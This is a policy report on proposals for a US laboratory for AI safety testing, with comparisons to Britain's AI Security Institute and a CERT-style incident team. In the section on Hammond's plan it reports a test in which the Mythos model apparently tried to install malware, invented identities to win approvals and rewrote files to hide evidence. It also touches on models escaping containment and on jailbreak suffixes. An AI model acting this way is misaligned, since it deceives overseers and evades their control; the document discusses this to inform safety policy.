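# Proposals for a US national laboratory for AI safety and evaluation, 2023 to 2026

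## National laboratories, federally funded research centers and the government's AI testing office

Between 2023 and 2026, think tanks, a federal advisory committee, members of Congress and the executive branch proposed several ways to give the US government a laboratory that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a laboratory would mainly evaluate models, using structured tests of what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. None of the proposals had become law in its original form by late 2026.

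These plans repeatedly mention federally funded research centers, which outside organizations run, and a small Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models.

### Federally funded research and development centers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization funded mostly by a federal agency and run by a university, nonprofit or company under a long-term agreement. One example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and landed several Mars rovers. NASA, its sponsor, sets the mission, provides the funds and oversees the work. The California Institute of Technology, its operator, manages the laboratory day to day.

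Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, sets the rules for these centers. Under the current interim version of that part, *FAR Overhaul*, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. It gets special access to government employees and facilities, and to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In exchange, the center must act in the public interest, stay objective and independent, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. This arrangement is appealing for AI testing because a thorough evaluator may need confidential information that a developer would not give to a rival.

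A federally funded research and development center can also pay more than a government agency, because its staff work for the center's operator and fall outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. The Federation does not claim that the center could match industry pay, but it expects some researchers to accept less money for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results.

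A written sponsoring agreement defines the center's purpose, sets terms for closing it and dividing its assets, and states whether it may work for anyone besides its sponsor. An agreement can last at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a review. The same limit appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *35.017–2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2016). In the review, the sponsor must assess whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the work, and whether the center has remained objective and cost-effective. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue. A center that its sponsor no longer needs either passes to another agency or closes. The Federation of American Scientists mentions past concerns that agencies weighed alternatives poorly at renewal and let centers take on work outside their missions.

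"National laboratory" usually means one of the Energy Department's research laboratories, such as Los Alamos or Lawrence Berkeley. The government owns nearly all of them, and contractors run them as federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) sponsored by the Energy Department. Many other FFRDCs have different sponsors. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Defense Department, with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. The nonprofit MITRE runs a much smaller center, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Some of the AI proposals use "national laboratory" loosely to mean any government-funded research laboratory, so the name alone does not show which department would be in charge.

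People have long disagreed about how closely a sponsor should supervise its center. An expert panel from the Institute for Defense Analyses, cited by the Federation, thought that the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratories choose the projects and methods. The Energy Department tightened its oversight after concerns about how it managed its centers, and then faced complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility.

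### The conditions for founding one

The codified rule, *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, lists ten conditions that a sponsor must meet before founding a center or changing the basic purpose and mission of an existing one. Four of them matter most for an AI laboratory.

The sponsor of a new FFRDC must first show that existing sources cannot effectively meet the need. This is a hurdle in AI because several FFRDCs already work in the field.

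The government must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. An agency that wants an outside laboratory because it has too few AI specialists still needs some to supervise the laboratory. There is therefore still a case for a competent office inside the agency, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST's existing AI testing office help oversee the new center.

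The third condition is reasonable continuity of support. A center that loses half its budget after two years cannot keep good researchers or finish long projects, and an agency that depends on yearly appropriations can make only limited promises of future funding.

Finally, the operator must be autonomous, or a clearly separate unit of its parent organization, and free of organizational conflicts of interest. The regulation lets industrial firms operate FFRDCs, but a company that sells frontier models would find it very hard to meet this condition at a center set up to test its own products and those of its competitors.

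The remaining six conditions are more procedural:

- The sponsor publishes notice of its plan.
- It notifies the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
- It sets up controls to keep costs reasonable.
- It defines the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from work that belongs with other contractors.
- It does not let the center manufacture in quantity unless legislation allows it.
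- The head of the sponsoring agency approves.

The government rewrote this part of the FAR in 2025 as part of an effort to make the whole regulation plainer and shorter. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the FAR, posted the new Part 35 on July 24, according to its notice *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The rewrite kept the substance of the ten conditions. The only practical change is that it calls for at least one public notice, published 90 days or more before the contract action, instead of at least three over a 90-day period, which reduces the sponsor's paperwork but doesn't save time.

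That text is a provisional "model deviation", which agencies can adopt in place of the codified wording until formal rulemaking is complete. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that virtually all agencies had done so. The FAR Council proposed a permanent version of Part 35 on September 18, 2026, in the second of three planned sets of rules. Wiley cautions in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) that the proposed rules generally go further than the interim text, so the final wording could still differ.

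### What Congress has to do

An agency can establish an FFRDC with the approval of its own head, and none of the ten conditions requires an act of Congress. The Commerce Department's purchasing rules, in *1335.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, already designate an official who can give that approval. Stricter rules apply to Defense Department appropriations. Before the Defense Department, the military departments, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA can spend that money on running a center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, the head of the agency must send Congress a report and wait 60 days. The list of agencies subject to this requirement does not include the Commerce or Energy departments.

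Congress can also act first, as it did in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which authorized the new Department of Homeland Security to establish one or more FFRDCs. The department created its first in April 2004. With or without a statute, the process is slow by the standards of AI development. The first notice for NIST's cybersecurity center dates from April 22, 2013, and MITRE won the contract to operate it about 17 months later, on September 24, 2014.

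Every route needs money from Congress, which authorizes programs and funds them in separate steps. An authorization is a law that creates a program or limits what the government may spend on it. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed each year, that provides the money. For example, a 2026 House discussion draft would authorize $100 million for the Commerce Department's AI testing office, but even if Congress passed it, the office would get none of that money until an appropriations act supplied it. An agency that founds an FFRDC under its existing powers can skip the authorization but still needs a new appropriation each year.

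### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's AI testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

CAISI manages voluntary agreements under which its staff assess AI companies' models and give the companies feedback. Signatories include Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also evaluates foreign models and, at least on paper, coordinates other federal agencies' work on AI risks. NIST plans for the office to test whether commercial systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological threats, study leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess how fast AI is progressing.

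The office has expertise but very little power. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), the news outlet Transformer described the office's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But neither companies nor other agencies have a legal duty to submit models to the office or act on its findings, and the White House made its main decisions about frontier models in 2026 largely without CAISI. The executive branch created the office and Congress has not established it in law, so a later administration could reorganize or close it far more easily than one created by statute.

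Published figures for CAISI's 2026 funding range from about $10 million to $55 million because they measure different things. The fiscal 2026 appropriations act, signed on January 23, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), provides $1,249,239,000 for NIST's research account and contains no separate line for CAISI (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). An accompanying explanatory statement, which carries the weight of a conference committee's report under section 4 of the act, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science as a whole, with up to $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI (quoted in Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*).

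*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June 2026, lists CAISI's current funding as $11.0 million. This is the best official figure, because Gates directs NIST's budget office and Szakal its policy and planning, but the slides do not explain why it is $1 million more than the $10 million appropriation. Transformer's estimate of about $15 million adds to that appropriation half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. CAISI therefore had $10 million to $11 million in regular funding and roughly $15 million with the loan, while the $55 million is for NIST's AI work in general. Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's closest foreign counterpart, had almost six times as much funding by Transformer's count.

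For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget to $854.0 million, from $1,183.9 million in 2026 (excluding congressional earmarks). By June, House appropriators had instead proposed $1,025.2 million, also excluding earmarks. A laboratory funded from NIST's budget would be exposed to swings of this size, even if its sponsor had promised continuity.

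### Three kinds of proposal

The most basic difference between the plans is where they would put the work. Some call for a new laboratory, often an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. It could pay more than the civil service and make understanding frontier models its mission. It would also have to meet all ten founding conditions and find an operator. Judging by earlier centers, it would open a year or more after the first public notice.

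Other plans would give a new mission to existing laboratories, especially those of the Energy Department, which already have large computers, security clearances and experience with weapons research. The conditions for founding an FFRDC also apply when a sponsor changes the basic purpose and mission of an existing one, but a sponsor can assign AI testing without that process if the work fits the laboratory's existing mission or special competency. An Energy laboratory with a long history in nuclear security could plausibly test a model for nuclear risks under this exception, while general research on how AI models behave fits less obviously.

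The remaining plans would build a larger office inside an agency, usually by expanding CAISI. The government could start immediately because staff and company agreements are already in place, and it would not need an outside operator or have to set up a new institution. But the office would still hire under federal rules and pay federal salaries, and more money alone would not require any company to hand over a model.

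## Two plans of 2023: a Manhattan Project for AI safety and Britain's Sentinel laboratory

In May 2023, before the US government had an AI testing office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, proposed a government project that could compel AI companies to take part. A month later the Tony Blair Institute, another think tank, published *A New National Purpose* (2023), in which former British prime minister Tony Blair and William Hague proposed a British laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Britain founded an AI testing institute that November, and its record gives some idea of how such a laboratory works in practice.

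### Hammond's five functions

Hammond first made his case in Politico's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* and expanded it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He liked the comparison to the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs because that program moved fast and tried to master a dangerous technology, whereas some AI safety advocates wanted to pause research on more powerful models. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus then expected a "weak" form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, by 2026. Hammond thought ordinary rulemaking, with its interagency reviews and public comment periods, would take too long.

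The project would have five functions:

- Bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off a race.
- Draw on the companies' expertise to build government-owned data centers quickly, with an "air gap" that cuts them off from outside networks so that a model could not escape onto the internet.
- Compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities.
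- Provide testbeds, or controlled computing environments, in which academics and other outside scientists could study the inner workings of large models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model.
- Run a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use, which would protect sensitive data and reduce its dependence on a few companies.

Hammond suggested that the Energy Department's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office could oversee the data centers. Officials at the Energy Department or another civilian agency such as NIST would supervise the joint venture with the companies. He also wanted independent safety groups such as Redwood Research to have a large say in the research priorities, or even to run the project.

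The venture would first sort AI research into three risk tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Green work, which uses or extends existing large models, could continue undisturbed, and Hammond expected this tier to cover nearly all commercial products. Orange work would include models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. Companies doing it would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Red work would include training runs so large that companies could carry them out only in the government's secure data centers, under official oversight.

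The computing power used in a training run could serve as a rough test for the orange and red tiers. Officials would have to lower the threshold whenever researchers found a more efficient way to train models. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the joint venture.

Hammond did not name a law that would give officials these powers. An agency's power to found a research center does not let it force private companies to train their models in government buildings, so the plan would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. Congress did not pass one, and CAISI still relies on voluntary agreements.

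### Paying for models that companies would not build

Hammond argued that only the government would pay to train some of the models from which researchers would learn most about safety, because companies would not expect to earn back the cost.

One example is a model that is easier to understand. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons, or small computing units, of its much older model GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that accounted for at least 80% of what they did, and the researchers found most of those neurons uninteresting. The interesting ones tend to do several jobs at once, which makes a model efficient but hard to interpret. A developer might be able to train a model that separates these jobs, but Hammond saw no company rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that would perform worse.

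He also wanted researchers to deliberately train models to misbehave so that they could study how failures develop, an idea he credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Hammond considered this too risky for a private organization. Independent researchers rarely had full access to large models or enough computing power to run extensive tests.

The largest expense would be training models far more powerful than companies could yet justify, which would show the government what AI could do years before such models became economical. Hammond gave an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 and wanted to spend "several billion dollars" on larger models. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, which he called pocket change for the US government. He gave no total budget for his project.

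The argument works better for the research models than for the giant ones. Nobody has an obvious commercial reason to spend heavily on a deliberately inefficient or badly behaved model. But companies already wanted larger models and were likely to build them as soon as they could afford to, so the government would only have gained a head start. That head start might have been short, since Blair and Hague wrote in June 2023 that billion-dollar training runs were already expected in the near term.

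### Would the laboratory create the danger?

A laboratory that trains the world's most powerful models to find out whether they are dangerous could cause the disaster it is trying to prevent. Hammond accepted that his project might jump straight to the kind of AI that the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns about, a superintelligence far beyond human ability.

He replied that it would be better to test for a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to superintelligence, under controlled conditions where researchers might catch a hostile system as it acted. If the pessimists were right about how hard it is to make AI safe, he wrote, either "we're dead anyway" or the project would produce solid evidence for shutting down AI development.

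The first half of this reply holds only if somebody else would soon have built the same system. Hammond believed they would, because he thought only an implausible worldwide crackdown could stop AGI. But he also wanted the project to train such models years before companies could afford to. If its containment failed, the project would have caused the catastrophe years earlier.

His reply also depends on the containment working. An air gap cuts a model off from the internet, but the model can still try to deceive the people who work with it. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described a 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos model by the British institute. Without specific instructions, the model reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers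 stopped the exercise after about an hour. The case supports Hammond's view that controlled tests can expose dangerous behavior. However, a company had already built the model, so the researchers did not need a government training program to find this behavior.

The Manhattan Project approach also faces a diplomatic objection. In March 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks warned that treating the global AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. They were criticizing a race to superintelligence, while Hammond was proposing a safety program. But a rival government might not believe the program was for safety if the United States were training the world's most powerful models at secret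 sites.

### Sentinel's objectives

Blair and Hague, a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader, agreed with Hammond that competition stopped companies from putting safety first, and that a government could not regulate a technology it did not understand. But they wanted Sentinel to assess the most capable existing models, and not to push capabilities further unless safety improved as well. Their plan avoids much of the objection to Hammond's, but it loses most of the early warning he wanted, because Sentinel would usually discover a dangerous ability only after a company had built it.

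Sentinel would develop ways to examine, control and contain advanced AI systems, and work out how to regulate them at the same time. This work would include deciding which evaluations to keep secret, since developers could train future models on published tests, which might let the models escape scrutiny.

Sentinel would also keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge of AI and give them advice they could trust. For example, its staff might judge whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown.

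The remaining objective was to support a wider range of AI research. Blair and Hague worried that companies were concentrating too heavily on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, because these were easiest to commercialize. They wanted the state to fund new algorithms that would be easier to interpret and control and might become just as capable. Hammond had made much the same argument about research the market neglects.

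Companies could first pledge to open their models to Sentinel. Later, international legislation might make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Companies might also have to complete Sentinel's evaluations before supplying their most capable models to participating governments.

### "Regulation is research"

Blair and Hague argued that "regulation is research; research is regulation". They pointed out that no theory predicts what a new model will be able to do, and that researchers keep finding new capabilities in existing models. A rule against dangerous capabilities is therefore of little use until someone works out how to detect them, and the tests need revising as models change.

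For this reason they wanted Sentinel to advise a new British AI regulator. Within five years, Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to keep nuclear energy safe and peaceful. Other countries could join, but Britain would start without waiting for them.

This is a good argument for giving a regulator close access to researchers, but it does not follow that one institution must do both jobs. One reason to separate them is that companies may be less open with testers who can also block their products.

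### Four conditions for success

Blair and Hague set out four "red lines" and thought that Sentinel would probably fail if the government crossed them.

The Sentinel proposal said the laboratory would need enough money to work at the cutting edge. It estimated that DeepMind had a budget of about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google, mostly for salaries and computing. The proposal did not request that exact amount, but it said that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally.

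Sentinel would also need the freedom to recruit top technical staff and make deals quickly, following the example of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder that operates under its own 2022 act of Parliament (ARIA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, 2026). Under the plan, a technical expert, such as the head of a leading AI company's laboratory, would run Sentinel. Its information security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models from leaking to hostile actors and to contain the models themselves.

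### What Britain built

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the department said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

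The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, or division, of that department. Unlike ARIA, it is therefore not a separate body with its own statute. In American terms, it resembles an enlarged CAISI more than an FFRDC.

The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that it had £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The Indian Express, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gave a lower count of about 100 employees in all. Transformer put the institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

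Larger figures for the institute's funding cover more than one year. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, allotted it £240 million, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last between three and four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026, without saying over what period.

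### How the institute compares with Sentinel

The institute's yearly budget is about one-fifteenth of the DeepMind figure. Even if the government spent the whole extra £120 million in one year, the total would be £186 million, less than a fifth of DeepMind's. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the institute has priority access to public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion, and computing was one of DeepMind's main costs. Testing a finished model is also much cheaper than training one. The institute has enough money to do respected work on other organizations' models, but not to run the broad research program that Blair and Hague had in mind.

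It has recruited well without ARIA's legal freedoms, hiring people from leading AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Its managers say they designed it "like a startup in the government". The institute therefore met the hiring condition in practice, but because its freedom is not set in law, a future government could restrict it without Parliament having to repeal anything.

Its leadership only partly meets the third condition. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He had a technical background but was not the head of a leading AI laboratory. Several people just below him came from the industry, including chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and chief technology officer Jade Leung. Leung left her full-time post at the end of September to become vice-chair. By November 30 the institute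 had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Outsiders have little evidence about whether the institute meets the fourth condition, information security. It works closely with Britain's security agencies, and companies trust it with unreleased models, but neither fact proves that it could contain a dangerous model or prevent its theft.

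The institute's research matches two of Sentinel's objectives fairly closely. The institute tests models and studies how to control them, and it advises ministers. The directors warned in their November letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's published examples of its research do not include the new types of algorithm that Blair and Hague wanted the state to fund.

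Britain also kept testing separate from regulation. The institute cannot approve or ban a model, although Transformer found that it informs regulators' work and has more influence in government than CAISI does. It moved closer to Sentinel's international role in late 2026, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

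Membership never became compulsory, and the institute still depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. By September, Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access to the newer Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The British AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. A US laboratory would be less likely to be denied new models, since most leading developers are American.

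### Did the proposal lead to the institute?

There is no direct evidence that Sentinel led to the institute. The government had launched its Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million specialist AI unit, in April 2023, two months before the proposal appeared. Blair and Hague praised the taskforce and asked for it to report directly to the prime minister. The Indian Express names Sunak as the institute's creator, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with a leading role in establishing it.

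Blair and Hague may have added to the pressure for a public testing body, but the government did not adopt all of their plan. They had wanted it to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and give the money to Sentinel. In March 2024 the government instead doubled the institute's funding to £100 million, as it announced in *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*.

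## The National AI Advisory Committee's rapid response team, October 2023

In October 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee recommended an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) to track AI incidents, coordinate responses to them and help developers test their systems. The plan was much more modest than Hammond's. ALRT would work from an existing research center, and it would not train frontier models or force companies to take part.

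### A committee that can only advise

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the commerce secretary to establish the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president and the White House's National AI Initiative Office. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, it functions "solely as an advisory body", and its members are unpaid. NIST expected to spend about $300,000 a year on the committee's meetings, travel and contract support, plus the time of one and a half employees. The committee cannot found a research center or order an agency to do so, so the rapid response team (ALRT) needed a department willing to create it.

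NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists 23 members, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, a trade union official and several professors. One professor, Ramayya Krishnan, was a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the Software Engineering Institute.

*Back to the future*, an opinion article in The Hill by Krishnan and Hebert (2023), had proposed ALRT by name three months earlier. Martial Hebert was another Carnegie Mellon dean. They wanted ALRT to be an FFRDC modeled on a computer security team at the Software Engineering Institute. The committee, which listed the article as further reading, did not name a host for ALRT but mentioned existing centers with skills in cybersecurity, AI engineering and systems integration. The Software Engineering Institute was an obvious candidate, so one committee member's university stood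 to gain from the plan.

### What the team would do

NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) described existing safety efforts as piecemeal. Volunteers ran a database of AI incidents, MITRE kept a catalog of attacks on AI systems, and companies had made voluntary promises to the White House. The committee wanted one institution to connect the companies that make AI systems with the organizations and people that use them. It gave ALRT six core activities:

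- Keep a current list of alerts, events and risks unique to AI, and help others respond to them. Examples included circulating deepfake videos, systems that leak users' information, criminal uses of AI and threats to the stability of financial markets.
- Help companies, universities and agencies develop ways to sort their systems by risk, test them and verify what they can do. The methods would include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
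- Work with industry, standards bodies, universities, state and federal agencies and civil society groups on consistent standards and good practice.
- Help develop and evaluate AI safety training for federal employees.
- Identify research priorities with the sponsoring agencies and outside partners, so that work on security, privacy and wider social risks keeps up with advances in AI.
- Share information about threats with other countries and help them build their own capacity, when directed to do so.

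ALRT would also write response plans for AI threats and use them to coordinate action on economic and national security problems, such as chemical and biological threats. It would leave ordinary cybersecurity to the bodies that already handled it.

It is unclear how much testing ALRT would do itself. NAIAC listed testing and verifying models among the capabilities the team would need, but its core activity would be helping developers test their own systems. Krishnan and Hebert had proposed a voluntary seal of approval, similar to the safety marks that independent laboratories give electrical products, but the committee left it out. A developer whose model did badly would therefore face no formal consequence, and ALRT could only recommend a fix.

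### Why the committee preferred an existing center

The Commerce Department would be ALRT's lead sponsor, with support from interested agencies such as the Defense or Energy departments. NAIAC thought an FFRDC with several sponsors could combine open, restricted and classified work, allowing it to serve businesses, civilian agencies and the military. This matters for AI because the same commercial model might answer customers' questions, run on an agency's network and help somebody design a weapon. Investigating the weapon risk may require classified knowledge that an ordinary standards office does not have.

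Companies could also share proprietary information with the center in a trusted setting. The committee wanted to start quickly, using existing legal authority and, where possible, existing money. It believed that several FFRDCs already had the right mission and skills. If so, the conditions for founding an FFRDC would not apply.

The committee did not estimate ALRT's cost or staffing, or explain how its sponsors would split the cost. Two months later, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) noted, in discussing how to fund the institute, that FFRDCs often have budgets above $100 million. A single team inside a center could cost far less. Relying on existing funds avoids a fight over new appropriations, but some agency would have to give up other work to pay for ALRT, and the committee could not require any agency to do so.

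### The precedent of 1988

The committee cited the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) as its precedent. It said the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had created CERT in response to the cybersecurity threats of the mid-1980s, but CERT was founded in late 1988.

On November 2 of that year, somebody released a self-spreading program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *The Morris Worm*, it hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet within 24 hours. A confidential memo to the head of DARPA soon recommended a "National Computer Infection Action Team", staffed around the clock. DARPA responded by establishing CERT at the Software Engineering Institute on November 14, as the magazine Communications of the ACM recounts.

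NAIAC said that this approach produced basic capabilities "within several months". That is plausible, since founding CERT took only 12 days, while NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC, a new center, took well over a year to set up. CERT also shows that several departments can support one team. The Defense Department still sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, now supports CERT's work there.

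However, CERT had advantages that ALRT would not have had. An attack had just disabled a tenth of the internet, and DARPA led the internet's development and could act alone. In 2023 no AI failure had caused comparable alarm, and the committee was asking several departments to agree on a shared project. CERT also started small, since its job when DARPA (1988) announced it in December was to help research users of the internet and serve as a prototype for other groups. ALRT would have covered commercial, civilian and military systems from the start, so it would probably have taken longer to become useful.

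### What became of the proposal

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. In December NAIAC backed the new institute and asked for enough "hard funding" to pay for full-time researchers, computing and support staff. It wanted the institute to do essential research itself rather than leave sensitive work to a consortium of volunteers from industry, universities and civil society. It also suggested that the institute develop standards for red teaming and consider a testbed where organizations could share information about failures. These tasks overlapped with ALRT's, but NAIAC did not mention ALRT in the December recommendation.

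In November the committee also moved part of the incident catalog into a separate proposal for a pilot system through which developers and users could report harm from AI systems already in use. ALRT lost much of its distinct purpose within two months, partly because of this recommendation.

The committee's records do not indicate that the White House adopted ALRT. In May 2024 NAIAC marked its recommendation on the AI Safety Institute as implemented, but it did not mark ALRT that way. NAIAC's *Impact* (2024), a one-page summary of advice that the executive order had put into practice, also omits the team.

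The National AI Advisory Committee approved a draft report with ten AI priorities for the new Trump administration on January 28, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. By July 2026 the committee had no meetings scheduled, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* told readers to email for a list of current members.

### The Software Engineering Institute's own team

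In late 2023 the Software Engineering Institute announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team resembles ALRT, but the dates show that it was not a response to the committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that researchers at the institute decided they needed such a team in the summer of 2023, and that it was partly operational by August and fully operational by October.

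The two projects were still closely related, since both grew in the same summer out of Carnegie Mellon's experience with CERT. In the announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the institute's director called for a coordination center "to support advancing the safe and responsible development and adoption of AI". The committee had used almost the same words to describe ALRT's purpose, so he had probably read its recommendation. But the university linked AISIRT to the executive order and did not mention the committee.

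AISIRT works with sponsors in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. It responds to incidents, looks for and manages vulnerabilities, and monitors new threats. It also takes reports from companies and the public through CERT's existing website.

By July 2026 those reports could also arrive through FLARE-AI, an open-source website that the institute's experts helped academic, industry and nonprofit researchers develop. Anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw and choose where to send it. If the report goes to CERT, specialists there and in AISIRT review it and, where necessary, arrange for the affected companies to fix and disclose the flaw. They can also give the flaw an identification number in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help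 Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that people often report a flaw to one company even though other companies' products may share it.

AISIRT thus does a good part of ALRT's first activity, for the flaws that people report to it. It falls well short of the rest:

- The Commerce Department does not lead its sponsorship, and its main focus is narrower than the mix of commercial, civilian and military work that the committee wanted.
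- Its work centers on security vulnerabilities. ALRT would also have followed deepfakes, criminal uses of AI and risks to financial markets.
- It has no government-wide role in setting research priorities or training federal employees.
- It looks for weaknesses in AI systems, but it does not run a general service that helps developers verify what their models can do.

Other organizations have taken up some of the remaining work. In October 2024, for example, MITRE and more than 15 companies launched a program for sharing protected information about attacks and accidents involving AI (MITRE, 2024).

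### Are faults in AI models like software vulnerabilities?

CERT is a good model for ALRT only if AI faults resemble the software vulnerabilities that CERT was built to handle. Greg Touhill, who directs the Software Engineering Institute's CERT division, thinks they mostly do. He said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that AI systems are still software, and that some reported problems arose because developers rushed to market and neglected ordinary good engineering. A central coordinator may be even more useful for AI than for other software, because dozens of products can be built on one model and inherit the same flaw.

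Touhill also described two important differences. It can be extremely difficult to tell an attack on a large AI system from a defect in it. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce a failure, which he attributed to models that keep learning as their data changes. Most deployed language models do not learn continuously, but their failures are similarly hard to reproduce because the models often choose words partly at random and developers update them.

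Faults in language models are also harder to repair. A programmer can often trace a software vulnerability to particular lines of code and patch them, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and further training may make a fault rarer without removing it. NAIAC pointed to research on "universal suffixes", strings of text that can make many different models comply with requests they are supposed to refuse. No single line of code causes this weakness, so developers can't fix it with a simple patch.

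The analogy is weakest when nobody has attacked the AI system. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Attacks include stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second group includes a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. In this second group, the system's security may be intact. Publishing the details could also do harm, because the kind of notice that helps companies patch software might teach people how to misuse a model that nobody can quickly fix.

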